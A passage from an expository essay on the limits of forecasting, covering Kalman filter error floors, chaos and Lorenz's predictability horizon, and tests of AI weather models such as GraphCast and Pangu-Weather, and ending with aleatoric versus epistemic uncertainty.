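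A summary does no harm if the last term is zero, which Catt notes happens exactly when the summary is a sufficient statistic. For the outsider with two independent clerks, the number of clerks who said "signed" is sufficient, because it makes no difference which of them said it. But suppose an assistant reported only whether the clerks agreed. They agree 82% of the time whether or not the official signed, so the outsider would learn nothing from the report, and the floor would rise from 0.048 back to 0.21.

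Time-series forecasters most commonly summarize the past by dropping old records. Catt shows that the resulting increase in log loss is the mutual information between the outcome and the dropped records, given the records kept. For some series, the increase is zero as long as the forecaster keeps a single observation. For the monthly series with a strong yearly cycle, the forecaster needs thirteen months of records to capture the seasonal pattern.

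### Noise, and why errors grow with lead time

Now take a case with nothing hidden. Let *x* be how far some quantity is from its normal level, such as today's temperature compared with the seasonal average. Each day, 90% of the gap carries over and a random shock *w* is added:

$$x(t+1) = 0.9\,x(t) + w(t)$$

The shocks are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The forecaster knows this rule and sees *x* exactly.

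The best forecast for tomorrow is 0.9 times today's value. The error is tomorrow's shock, so the floor for squared error is 1. To forecast two days ahead, apply the rule twice:

$$x(t+2) = 0.81\,x(t) + 0.9\,w(t) + w(t+1)$$

Two shocks are now unknown. The earlier one has shrunk to 90% of its size, so it contributes 0.9² = 0.81 to the error variance, and the total is 1.81. Continuing in this way, the error variance *h* days ahead is

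$$1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots + 0.81^{h-1} = \frac{1 - 0.81^h}{0.19},$$

which agrees with the general formula that Catt gives for this type of process. If *x* is 10 today, the forecasts are as follows:

| Days ahead | Best forecast | Error variance | Standard deviation of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 3.43 | 1.85 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 5.19 | 2.28 |
| Long-run average | 0 | 5.26 | 2.29 |

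The last row is for someone who knows only how *x* behaves in the long run and has no idea what it is today. Twenty days ahead, knowing today's value exactly reduces the squared error by only about 1.5% compared with that person. More precise measurements could not help, since the forecaster already sees *x* perfectly and the shocks have not happened yet. (Whether the shocks are truly random or the result of causes that nobody recorded makes no difference to the calculation.)

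The error levels off because old shocks fade. If all of the gap carried over instead of 90%, the process would be a random walk, in which shocks never fade. The error variance would then rise by 1 every day without limit, reaching 20 after 20 days.

### A noisy state seen through a noisy sensor

Most forecasters face both problems. Suppose *x* follows the same rule, but the forecaster now sees it only through a sensor whose readings each have an independent random error with variance 4. The forecaster wants to predict the true value of *x* and can use every reading so far.

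The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which updates an estimate each time a new measurement arrives. Rudolf Kalman invented it, and NASA used it in the 1960s to estimate the paths of Apollo spacecraft (Koski, 2013, *Kalman Filtering*). The lowest possible error follows from five steps.

1. Before today's reading, the forecaster has a forecast of today's *x*. Call its error variance *P*.

2. The reading *y* arrives. The forecaster moves the estimate part of the way towards it, by a fraction *K* of the gap between the reading and the forecast. The new error is (1 − *K*) times the old error, minus *K* times the sensor's error, so its variance is
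$$(1-K)^2 P + 4K^2.$$

3. The value of *K* that makes this as small as possible is *P*/(*P* + 4). A poor forecast (large *P*) means moving most of the way to the reading, and a good one means hardly moving. Substituting this value of *K* gives an error variance of
$$\frac{4P}{P+4}.$$

4. To forecast tomorrow's *x*, the forecaster multiplies the estimate by 0.9. This multiplies the error variance by 0.81, and tomorrow's shock adds 1.

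5. After many days the error variance settles down, so tomorrow's value equals today's:
$$P = 0.81 \times \frac{4P}{P+4} + 1$$

Multiplying out gives *P*² − 0.24*P* − 4 = 0, whose only positive solution is about 2.12. The sensor's errors raise the floor from 1.00 to 2.12, of which 1.00 comes from tomorrow's shock and 1.12 from not knowing exactly what *x* is today.

Step 5 is a simple case of the Riccati equation, which appears throughout estimation theory. TU Berlin's *Steady-State Kalman Filter and the DARE* shows that the error variance approaches the solution steadily from above or below, so a forecaster who starts with no knowledge of *x* and one who starts knowing it exactly end up with the same error variance. Lall points out in *The Kalman filter* that none of these variances depend on the readings, so someone who knows the rule and the size of the noise can calculate the floor before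 collecting any data.

Better sensors lower the error floor but cannot remove it. *ECE531 Homework Assignment Number 10 Solution* (2011), from a course at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, works through the same process with a sensor error variance of 1 instead of 4. The floor is then 1.48, and a simulation with 5,000 runs gave matching errors. Even with a perfect sensor, the floor would be 1.00, the variance of the shock.

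The sensor also matters less for distant forecasts. Its errors raise the floor from 3.43 to 3.91 for a forecast five days ahead, but only from 5.19 to 5.21 for one twenty days ahead. At twenty days, nearly all the error comes from shocks that come after the forecast is made, so a better sensor would improve tomorrow's forecast but hardly affect next month's.

A sensor can keep the forecast error bounded even when the state itself wanders without limit. For a random walk whose steps and sensor noise both have variance 1, Koski finds that the mean squared error of a one-step forecast can't fall below about 1.62. Without a sensor, the error would keep growing forever.

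These figures are the lowest possible if the shocks and sensor errors follow a normal distribution. For other distributions, the Kalman filter is still the best of the methods that use only weighted sums of the readings, but a more complicated method might do better.

### A deterministic rule with a permanent floor

Without the shocks, the forecaster might be able to remove the floor by taking enough readings to average away the sensor's errors. Whether this works depends on how the rule changes small errors.

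If *x* shrinks by 10% a day and there are no shocks, any error in the estimate shrinks too, and Koski shows the floor falls to zero. If *x* never changes, the forecaster measures the same number repeatedly, and the error variance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of readings. In Koski's simulation of this case, the true value was −0.9705, and the estimate after 1,000 readings was −0.9667.

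Now suppose *x* grows by 20% a day, with no shocks at all:

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t)$$

The sensor's error variance is still 4. The future is completely determined by the present, and someone who knew *x* exactly today could forecast it perfectly for ever. With the sensor, step 4 now multiplies the error variance by 1.2² = 1.44 and adds nothing, so the equation for the floor becomes

$$P = 1.44 \times \frac{4P}{P+4}.$$

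Dividing both sides by *P* gives *P* + 4 = 5.76, so *P* is 1.76. The floor stays there no matter how many readings the forecaster collects.

Old readings lose their value too quickly to help. Yesterday's reading multiplied by 1.2 estimates today's *x* with an error variance of 4 × 1.44 = 5.76. A reading from ten days ago, scaled up to today, has an error variance of more than 150. Precision is 1 divided by the error variance. Each reading adds 0.25 to the precision of the estimate, and each day's growth divides the total by 1.44. The two effects balance when the forecast's precision is 0.57, which corresponds to an error variance of 1.76.

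Dividing by *P* assumed that *P* was not zero, but zero is also a solution. It describes a forecaster who starts out knowing *x* exactly and never needs the sensor. *Feedback Capacity and a Variant of the Kalman Filter* (2020) gives the non-zero solution as the long-run error for systems without shocks. In this example, any initial uncertainty, however small, leads to that solution. An initial error variance of one millionth would grow to about 1.72 after 50 days.

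Bocquet, Gurumoorthy and colleagues (2016), in *Degenerate Kalman filter error covariances and their convergence onto the unstable subspace*, prove a general result for systems with many variables that follow a linear rule without shocks and are observed through noisy sensors. Such a system can shrink errors in some directions and amplify them in others. The forecaster's uncertainty shrinks toward zero in the directions where errors shrink, but persists where they grow. If the sensors cover the directions of growth well enough, the remaining uncertainty settles at a level that does not depend on how uncertain the forecaster was at the start.

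The example is artificial in that a quantity growing by 20% a day soon becomes so large that an error variance of 1.76 is negligible. A permanent floor matters more in systems that amplify small errors while their quantities stay within a limited range, as chaotic systems like the atmosphere do.

### Belief states and long histories

A forecaster who can't see the state can still track how likely each possible state is, given everything observed so far. This probability distribution is called the belief state. For the outsider it is a single number, which starts at 70% and moves to 95.5% or 20.6% when the clerk speaks. For the Kalman filter it is a bell curve, which the current estimate and its error variance describe completely. Engineers use belief states to guide robots whose exact location is uncertain.

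A forecaster updates a belief state in two ways. When an observation arrives, the forecaster raises the probability of the states that would make it likely and lowers the others. When time passes, the forecaster applies the rule of motion to every possible state and spreads the probabilities out to allow for random shocks. To forecast an outcome, the forecaster works out its probability in each possible state and averages these, weighting each by how likely the state is.

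The belief state summarizes the past without losing anything relevant to the future. Koski points out that a forecaster using the Kalman filter can discard all the earlier readings and keep only the current estimate. The latest reading alone is not enough. Yesterday's value added nothing to today's when the forecaster could see *x* exactly, but when each reading contains an error, older readings help show whether the newest one is too high or too low.

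In the example with shocks and a sensor error variance of 4, a one-step forecast made with no readings has an error variance of 5.26. The first reading lowers it to 2.84, the second to 2.35, the third to 2.20 and the fourth to 2.15. Infinitely many earlier readings would lower it only to 2.12. Because the state keeps changing, a reading from last month contains little information about today's state, and the forecaster never learns that state exactly.

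A long history of observations can also fail to help because the observations don't depend on the part of the state that matters. If a sensor measures only the sum of two unchanging quantities, the forecaster will eventually know the sum almost exactly but will never learn from the readings how much each quantity contributes. A different kind of measurement would be more useful than more readings of the sum.

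Catt describes the limit on forecasting for someone who knows the entire past of a series. The uncertainty that remains about the next value is the entropy rate. It is 1 bit for a fair coin, even after a million tosses, and zero for rain that strictly alternates with dry weather.

Bocquet and colleagues note that the belief state is usually intractable to compute exactly for complex systems such as weather models, so forecasters often approximate it. They run a model many times, typically about 100, from slightly different starting points and use the spread of the results as a measure of their uncertainty. This approximation adds error, so a forecast's error can be well above the floor even when the model and the observations are as good as possible.

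## Chaos and how far ahead weather can be forecast

The atmosphere obeys known physical laws, yet forecasts of day-to-day weather lose their value after a week or two, largely because the atmosphere is chaotic. Like the unstable state in the previous section, a chaotic system amplifies small differences between starting states, but its quantities stay within a limited range. Forecast errors therefore grow until they are as large as the ordinary variation in the weather. The lead time at which this happens is called the predictability horizon. Beyond it, forecasts are no more accurate than the long-run average.

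### A rule that doubles every error

One of the simplest chaotic systems takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. Starting from 0.3, this rule gives 0.6, then 0.2 (1.2 minus 1), then 0.4. The rule involves no chance, so a person who knew the starting number exactly could predict every later one.

Suppose the forecaster knows the starting number only to within a millionth. Each step doubles the uncertainty. After 10 steps it is about a thousandth, which still allows a good forecast. After 20 steps it has grown by a factor of 2<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.05 million, and covers the whole range, so the original measurement no longer helps. The lowest achievable average squared error is then about 0.083, the variance of a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

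| Steps | Uncertainty, starting from a millionth | Uncertainty, starting from a billionth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| 20 | whole range | 0.001 |
| 30 | whole range | whole range |

A measurement a thousand times more precise delays the failure by only ten steps, because 2<sup>10</sup> is about 1,000.

The reason is easiest to see in binary, where doubling a number moves every digit one place to the left and subtracting the 1 removes the leading digit. Someone who knows a number to within a millionth knows about 20 of its binary digits. Each step removes one of them, so after about 20 steps the forecast depends entirely on digits that nobody measured.

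In most chaotic systems the growth factor varies from moment to moment, so mathematicians use a long-run average rate, the Lyapunov exponent *λ*. A small error *ε* grows roughly as *ε*e<sup>*λt*</sup>, and it reaches the size *R* of the whole range after a time

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the doubling rule, *λ* is ln 2, or 0.69 per step. The horizon *T* grows very slowly as measurements improve, but it has no upper limit. Forecasting 100 steps ahead requires knowing the starting value to 100 binary digits, which is possible in principle but which no real instrument can achieve.

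The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the best-known system of this kind, a set of three equations, in 1963. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, points out that a forecaster can forecast this system as far ahead as they like by making the initial error small enough. The horizon also depends on where the forecast starts. A ring of neighbouring states stays together for a long time from some starting points, but from others it soon spreads so far that the forecaster can predict almost nothing.

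### Lorenz's many-scale argument

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that fluids with small eddies inside larger ones can be unpredictable in a stronger sense than the 1963 equations, which contain no such eddies. In that case, two nearly identical states become as different as two random ones within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

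A storm system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, which contain eddies. Errors grow faster in small features than in large ones, and they soon spread to the larger features around them. Better instruments can confine the initial error to smaller features, but it grows faster there, so each improvement extends the forecast range by less than the one before.

Palmer gives an example with round numbers. Suppose a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, ignores any variation inside a box, and makes good forecasts for 7 days. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model include smaller features. If errors in the smaller features grow twice as fast with each halving, the first halving adds 3.5 days, the second adds 1.75, and so on. The total approaches 14 days but never passes it, however powerful the computer.

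Lorenz's own ratio was about 0.63 instead of one half. If *T*<sub>1</sub> is the time an error takes to spread from the second-largest scale to the largest, an error that starts at a vanishingly small scale takes

$$T_1\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{T_1}{1-0.63} \approx 2.7\,T_1.$$

Shen, Pielke and Zeng (2024), in *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, reconstruct the calculation from Lorenz's figures. Lorenz used 21 scales, each half the size of the last, from wavelengths of 40,000 km (once round the Earth) down to 38 metres. The last stage took 6.7 days, which gives these totals:

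| Wavelength at which the error starts | Time to reach the largest scale |
|---|---|
| 20,000 km | 6.7 days |
| 5,000 km | 13.6 days |
| 625 km | 17.0 days |
| 78 km | 17.8 days |
| 38 m | 18.1 days |
| Vanishingly small | 18.1 days |

Shrinking the features that contain the error a thousandfold, from 78 km to about 76 metres, extends the forecast horizon by less than seven hours. Eliminating error in everything smaller than 38 metres adds about a minute and a half in total. Lorenz's full calculation gave a slightly shorter horizon of 16.8 days for the largest scale, a few days for ordinary weather systems and about an hour for cumulus clouds.

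The ratio of 0.63 comes from the way energy varies with scale in a turbulent fluid. Let *k* be the wavenumber, which doubles when the wavelength halves, and *E*(*k*) the energy of motion at that wavenumber. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, note that these two quantities combine to give a time in only one way:

$$\tau(k) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{k^3E(k)}}$$

If energy falls off as *k*<sup>−5/3</sup>, as in the standard theory of turbulence, the time is proportional to *k*<sup>−2/3</sup>. Halving the wavelength then multiplies the time by 2<sup>−2/3</sup>, or about 0.63. If energy fell off as *k*<sup>−3</sup>, every stage would take equally long by this formula, and the total would have no limit. In the atmosphere, the steeper law describes large weather systems and the shallower one smaller features, so the stages at small scales still shrink and the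 total stays finite.

Nobody has derived such a limit from the full Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. In 2024, Palmer described the question as open and linked it to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. For a fluid that moves in only two dimensions, however, mathematicians have proved that a small enough initial error allows a good forecast for any length of time. Leung and colleagues reconcile this with Lorenz's result, which also came from a two-dimensional model, by pointing out that the proof requires the forecaster to resolve even the tiny scales at which viscosity smooths out the flow. No weather model comes close to that resolution, and until one does, making models finer brings the diminishing returns that Lorenz described.

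Shen and colleagues are more sceptical. They calculate the ratio between successive stages from Lorenz's own table and find that it is not constant, because the exponent, which should always be 0.67, varies between 0.50 and 2.17. They also show that the series no longer converges if it includes every wavenumber (1, 2, 3, 4 and so on) instead of only the doublings. The irregular ratios are a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 16.8 days. The objection about convergence is weaker, because it treats neighbouring wavenumbers, such as 1,000 and 1,001, as separate stages that an error must pass through in turn, although the features they describe are almost the same size.

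Lorenz's argument became known as the "butterfly effect" after a 1972 talk in which he asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. The butterfly is a poor example. Pielke, Shen and Zeng object in a Physics Today letter, *Butterfly effects*, that molecular friction would damp out anything as small as a wingbeat. Durran and Weyn (2016) reach a similar practical conclusion from Lorenz's model, calculating that missing every feature with a wavelength of 38 metres would not matter unless the forecaster knew the largest-scale winds to within 0.003%. The errors that matter in practice are in storm clouds and larger features.

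### Where the two-week figure came from

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's many-scale argument. In 1966 Charney and colleagues, a panel planning a global system of weather observations, compared computer models of the atmosphere and concluded that the limit was "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer". *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces this limit to a model by Mintz and Arakawa in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

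The panel's results varied more than the single figure suggests. In one set of runs, all predictability in the Northern Hemisphere disappeared after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the kind of error the panel introduced. In another model, errors took six or seven days to double.

Lorenz's own estimates were a little longer. In the 1960s he suggested "perhaps three weeks", but warned that this depended on assumptions he could not rigorously defend. In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), he gave a doubling time for errors of two to four days and explained how a limit could arise even with perfect knowledge of the large weather systems. Errors in small features would reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so they would cause errors of about one degree and one metre per second in the large systems, and these errors would then double every three days. A one-degree error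 would grow to ten degrees in ten days if its growth did not slow. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day forecasts had an absolute limit of "a few weeks".

The two-week limit was originally justified by a five-day doubling time for errors, which is far too slow by current estimates. Those are closer to one day for errors of the size that forecasters now face. Errors that double daily grow about 16,000-fold in two weeks. Many later estimates still put the limit near two weeks, partly because forecasters now start with much smaller errors and partly because the smallest errors grow even faster.

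### A model forecasts its own twin

Most later estimates come from twin experiments. A researcher runs a weather model from one starting state and treats the result as the true weather. The researcher then changes the starting state slightly, runs the same model again and treats the second run as the forecast. The difference between the two runs is the forecast error. Lorenz (1982) described this method as common practice.

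A real forecast goes wrong because the starting state is inaccurate and because the model is imperfect. In a twin experiment the model is perfect, since it also produced the "weather" being forecast, so all the error comes from the starting state. Once the two runs are no more alike than two random days from the same season, the starting state is no longer useful. By then their average squared difference is twice the natural variance of the weather, because both runs vary. Forecasting the long-run average would give half that error.

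*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) summarises the main modern estimates. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found that cutting today's initial errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In "perfect twin" experiments by Judt and by Selz, using models detailed enough to simulate storm clouds directly, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

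In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested how shrinking the initial error affects the forecast horizon. They used ICON, a German weather model based on the equations of physics. They set typical present-day errors in the starting state as 100%, reduced them in stages to 0.1%, and ran five slightly different forecasts at each level. Between 100% and 10%, the results followed the doubling rule, with each proportional improvement adding the same amount of time. Below 10%, the gains shrank and the horizon approached 12 to 13 days.

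The gains dwindle because tiny errors grow quickly in storms. In the most detailed version of ICON, tiny differences first grew where there was rain and rising air, and their energy increased about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. The differences then spread outwards from the storms and, over the following days, into the large weather systems, where they doubled about once a day. Today's initial errors already affect the large systems when the forecast begins, so they skip the early stages.

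The estimates of 12 and 17 days differ partly because they use different definitions. Selz and Craig counted a forecast as lost when the energy of the differences reached 25% of its final level, while the longer figures refer to the point at which errors stop growing. A more serious problem is that the twin design measures how predictable the model is, so a model that is too smooth or leaves out an important process will give the wrong horizon for the real atmosphere.

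### The practical horizon

These limits are estimates of the intrinsic horizon, the lead time that forecasts would approach if the model were perfect and the initial error shrank towards zero. The practical horizon, which is how far ahead forecasts are useful with current instruments and models, is shorter. *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015) explains that errors in the model and in the starting state make each other worse, so a less accurate model loses the information in the starting state sooner.

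Forecasters often use the anomaly correlation to measure how far ahead forecasts are useful in practice. They subtract the normal value for the time of year from both the forecast and the actual weather, then calculate how closely the two patterns of departures match. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. By convention, a forecast counts as useful while the score is at least 0.6. Forecasters usually apply the test to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level, because it shows large weather systems clearly.

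AI models now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, and leading weather centres have begun to use them. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that forecasts from Pangu-Weather, an AI model from 2023, scored above 0.6 for 9.3 days. Forecasts from a similar network that they trained themselves did so for 9.1 days. These figures suggest that in 2026 the practical horizon for a single forecast of large-scale pressure patterns is a little over nine days, though they come from tests on past weather rather than live forecasts, and newer systems may do somewhat better.

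A forecast that scores 0.6 is still modestly better than the seasonal average. If it varies as much as the real weather does, its squared error is 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8 times the natural variance. Shrinking every predicted departure from normal to 60% of its size lowers this to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 times. The conventional cut-off therefore comes earlier than the predictability horizon defined above.

The horizon also depends on what is being forecast. In *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, Kieu (2024) estimates that forecasts of 500-hectopascal height stop beating simple benchmarks after about two weeks. The range is only one to two days for rain from storms and one to three days for the intensity of a mature tropical cyclone. A forecast several days ahead can therefore be good for locating a low-pressure system but useless for predicting which town will get a thunderstorm.

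Some forecasts remain useful for much longer. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 finding that ensembles, which are sets of runs from slightly different starting points, have some skill for about 23 days. Leung and colleagues attribute the extra range mainly to averaging over time and to slowly changing parts of the climate system, such as sea-surface temperature, which influences the weather above it. Sea-surface temperature can help a forecaster predict whether next month will be warmer than normal, but not whether it will rain on a particular day.

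The spread of an ensemble also shows when the weather can be forecast unusually far ahead, or only for an unusually short time. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) says that errors spread rapidly from small scales only intermittently, and ensembles can give warning of this.

Selz and Craig's results imply that better starting states would still help a great deal, because present errors are about ten times larger than the level at which gains begin to dwindle. Similarly, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the largest initial errors in forecasts of two winter storms were at the longest wavelengths. Measuring large features better might therefore have improved those forecasts more than adding finer detail.

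### Starting states tuned with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim studied the intrinsic horizon by searching for a starting state from which an AI model could reproduce a month of real weather, instead of asking how fast errors grow.

Vonich and Hakim used Google DeepMind's GraphCast model and took their record of real weather from ERA5, a reconstruction of the past atmosphere by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For each start time, they ran a forecast from the ERA5 state and compared it with what happened next. They calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the total error, adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeated this many times. They began with two days of weather, then extended the period in steps of three days because fitting the whole period at once is much harder.

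They tuned the starting states for two times on every day of 2020, 732 in all, using the following 14 days of weather. After ten days, forecasts from the tuned states had 86% less squared error than ordinary GraphCast forecasts. The reduction was at least 77% in every case. For a subset of 61 start times, they used more precise arithmetic and tuned the states on 32 days of weather. The anomaly correlation for 500-hectopascal height then stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some skill remained for 33 days. The adjustments were small, about the size of typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

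A forecaster could not have made these forecasts, because the information used to make them included the weather to be forecast. To see why this matters, suppose someone watches the doubling rule run for 35 steps and then looks for a starting number, within a millionth of the measured one, that reproduces all 35. Such a number exists, because the true starting number reproduces them. But finding it afterwards doesn't help a forecaster who has only the first 20 binary digits and can still forecast only 20 steps ahead.

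The 14-day experiment supports this reading. Its forecasts stayed better than the ordinary ones until about day 30, although the tuning used no weather after day 14. A run that closely matches the real atmosphere for 14 days has, in effect, a very good starting state on day 14. The advantage lasted about 16 days from that point, which is close to the traditional limit. In the 32-day experiment, the forecasts lost their skill about a day after the tuning period.

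The result is still relevant to the intrinsic horizon. The version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used has a grid spacing of one degree, about 110 km at the equator, which is too coarse to represent individual storm clouds. If errors from such small features always overwhelmed the large weather systems within two weeks, a model this coarse should not stay close to the real atmosphere for a month, whatever its starting state. Vonich and Hakim infer that small features may affect large ones only weakly, and that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns may be predictable for at least 30 days.

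Another explanation is that the tuning compensates for GraphCast's own faults. A chaotic model responds strongly to small changes in its starting state, so someone who knows what weather followed can adjust millions of numbers in that state to bring the forecast closer to it. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned states to Pangu-Weather. Four days ahead, the tuned states reduced the squared error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather. That was Pangu-Weather's largest average gain, and some of its forecasts got worse. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather cannot use everything in the tuned states. It takes one moment as input where GraphCast takes two, and it has no input for vertical wind. Even so, much of the improvement seems to be specific to GraphCast, and Vonich and Hakim accept that the adjustments mix real corrections with compensation for the model's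 errors.

Some evidence suggests that the corrections are partly real. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. Repeating the experiment for 12 start times with a different reconstruction of past weather gave similar gains.

A forecaster could use one part of the correction in real time, the average adjustment over all 732 cases, because it does not depend on knowing the coming weather. Adding it to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2% over 30 days. Nearly all the benefit came from adjustments specific to each start time, and Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find those in advance. Better observations might supply some of them, but the experiment does not show how many.

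### AI weather models and the butterfly effect

How far the GraphCast result applies to the real atmosphere also depends on whether AI models handle small errors realistically. Selz and Craig gave six AI models the same test as ICON, using starting states from a day in June 2021 with active storms over North America. They checked for six features of the butterfly effect, including fast early error growth, error growth in areas of rain, and a forecast horizon that stops lengthening as the initial error shrinks. No AI model reproduced all six in a physically consistent way.

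| Model | Early growth of tiny errors | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|
| ICON (physics-based) | Very fast, in areas of rain | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora | Slow | None |
| FourCastNet, NeuralGCM (ordinary processor) | Slow | None |
| GraphCast (graphics processor) | Fast, from numerical noise | About 15 days |
| GraphCast (ordinary processor), NeuralGCM (graphics processor) | Fast, from numerical noise | About 17 days |
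| FourCastNet (graphics processor), GenCast | Slightly fast, from numerical noise | Unclear |

In the models without a limit, tiny errors grew at the same steady rate as large ones, as in the doubling rule. If these models were right, forecasters could extend their range indefinitely by measuring the atmosphere more precisely. The apparent limit in the other models came from rounding errors. Graphics processors, the chips that normally run AI models, use rounded arithmetic, and the resulting errors were larger than the differences that Selz and Craig had introduced. When they ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared.

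Selz and Craig conclude that physics-based models are the better guide to the intrinsic horizon. GraphCast may follow the real weather so easily because it lacks the process that would make its forecasts diverge, which weakens the case for 30 days. The question remains open because ICON could exaggerate the influence of small features, and Selz and Craig tested only one starting date. Their finding doesn't mean that AI models are worse at everyday forecasting, since errors in AI and physics-based models grow at similar rates at present-day error levels.

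Hassanzadeh and colleagues (August 2026) attribute the missing butterfly effect in AI models to the training data. The models usually learn from snapshots of the atmosphere taken 6 to 24 hours apart, on a grid too coarse to show storm clouds. Small, fast motions are absent from the data, so a model can learn their average effect on larger weather systems without learning how they amplify errors.

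They tested the idea on an artificial system, also devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same design on different versions of the data. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at short intervals developed rapid error growth much like that of the true system, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Leaving out the fast variables and the short time steps made errors grow roughly eight times more slowly than in the true system.

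This experiment also narrows down the cause. Selz and Craig had suspected the training data too, but blamed errors in reconstructions of past weather. The artificial system had no such errors, and the butterfly effect still disappeared when Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed the small, fast motions.

AI models can also forecast backwards. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to work out yesterday's weather from today's, and it remained useful for 6.5 days into the past. A physics-based model run in reverse breaks down almost at once, because friction, which normally smooths out small differences, amplifies them when time runs backwards. The network could forecast backwards because the coarse data contain so little of the small-scale motion that friction acts on.

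Pangu-Weather allows a test on real weather because it has four versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each version on its own. As the time step shortened from 24 hours to 1, the growth of tiny errors came to resemble the rapid growth in ICON, and the time for which forecasts stayed skilful fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

Part of that fall may come simply from taking more steps. The 24-hour version needs nine steps for a nine-day forecast and the 1-hour version needs 216, and each step can add new errors. Pangu-Weather's designers meant the short-step versions only to fill the gaps between longer steps. The 1-hour version also produced too much fine detail, and its errors did not consistently start in areas of rain as they do in physics-based models. The artificial system is therefore better evidence, because Hassanzadeh and colleagues could add or remove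 its fast variables without changing the time step. Kieu found a similar pattern with a much simpler AI model, which forecast better when it jumped straight to the target day than when it advanced an hour at a time. That result fits either explanation, because a single jump skips the fast motions and also avoids the build-up of errors from repeated steps.

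## Irreducible in principle or only with present data

In 1814 the French scholar Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse all this information. Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain for such an intellect. It would know every eddy in the atmosphere, so its error floor for next month's weather would be zero. In this view, error floors are above zero only because human forecasters lack facts or computing power.

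Researchers still disagree about how much of the uncertainty in forecasts is irreducible in principle. They usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from facts the forecaster is missing and so should shrink with better data or models. Some researchers hold that certain processes, above all quantum ones, contain chance that no knowledge could remove. Others hold that uncertainty is only ever irreducible for a forecaster with a particular model and set of information.

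### Atoms, coins and engineers

Take a radioactive atom with a half-life of one hour. It has a 50% chance of decaying in the next hour, and according to standard quantum mechanics nothing about the atom beforehand settles whether it will. An atom that has survived for a week is no closer to decaying than a new one. The Brier floor is 0.25 for every forecaster, including Laplace's intellect. (Some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic, but in the best known of them nobody can learn the hidden details well enough to improve the forecast.)

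Engineers who assess the safety of structures need a definition of irreducible uncertainty that works for wind and concrete as well as atoms. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if they don't. The label can therefore change when someone invents a better instrument. In a lecture summarising the idea, Chabridon (2020) says the label depends more on the analyst's choice than on nature.

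*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could forecast a toss better than chance, though most people treat it as pure chance. The uncertainty about the toss is therefore epistemic in a model that includes the physical state and aleatoric in one that leaves it out.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts this argument for dice but not for fundamental physics. It distinguishes practical irreducibility, which depends on the chosen model, from irreducibility that is part of the underlying theory. That distinction seems right, and it settles the dispute for atoms and dice, but not for elections, illnesses or school grades, where no theory specifies how much chance there is. Chaos might amplify quantum chance enough to affect such events, but forecasters' ordinary ignorance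 adds so much more error that removing the quantum part would hardly change their scores.

The distinction guides spending on research. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, from the National Academies Press, reviews the work of a committee on earthquake hazards that insisted analysts keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate and show users the epistemic part in full. Much of the effort in such an assessment goes into the epistemic part.

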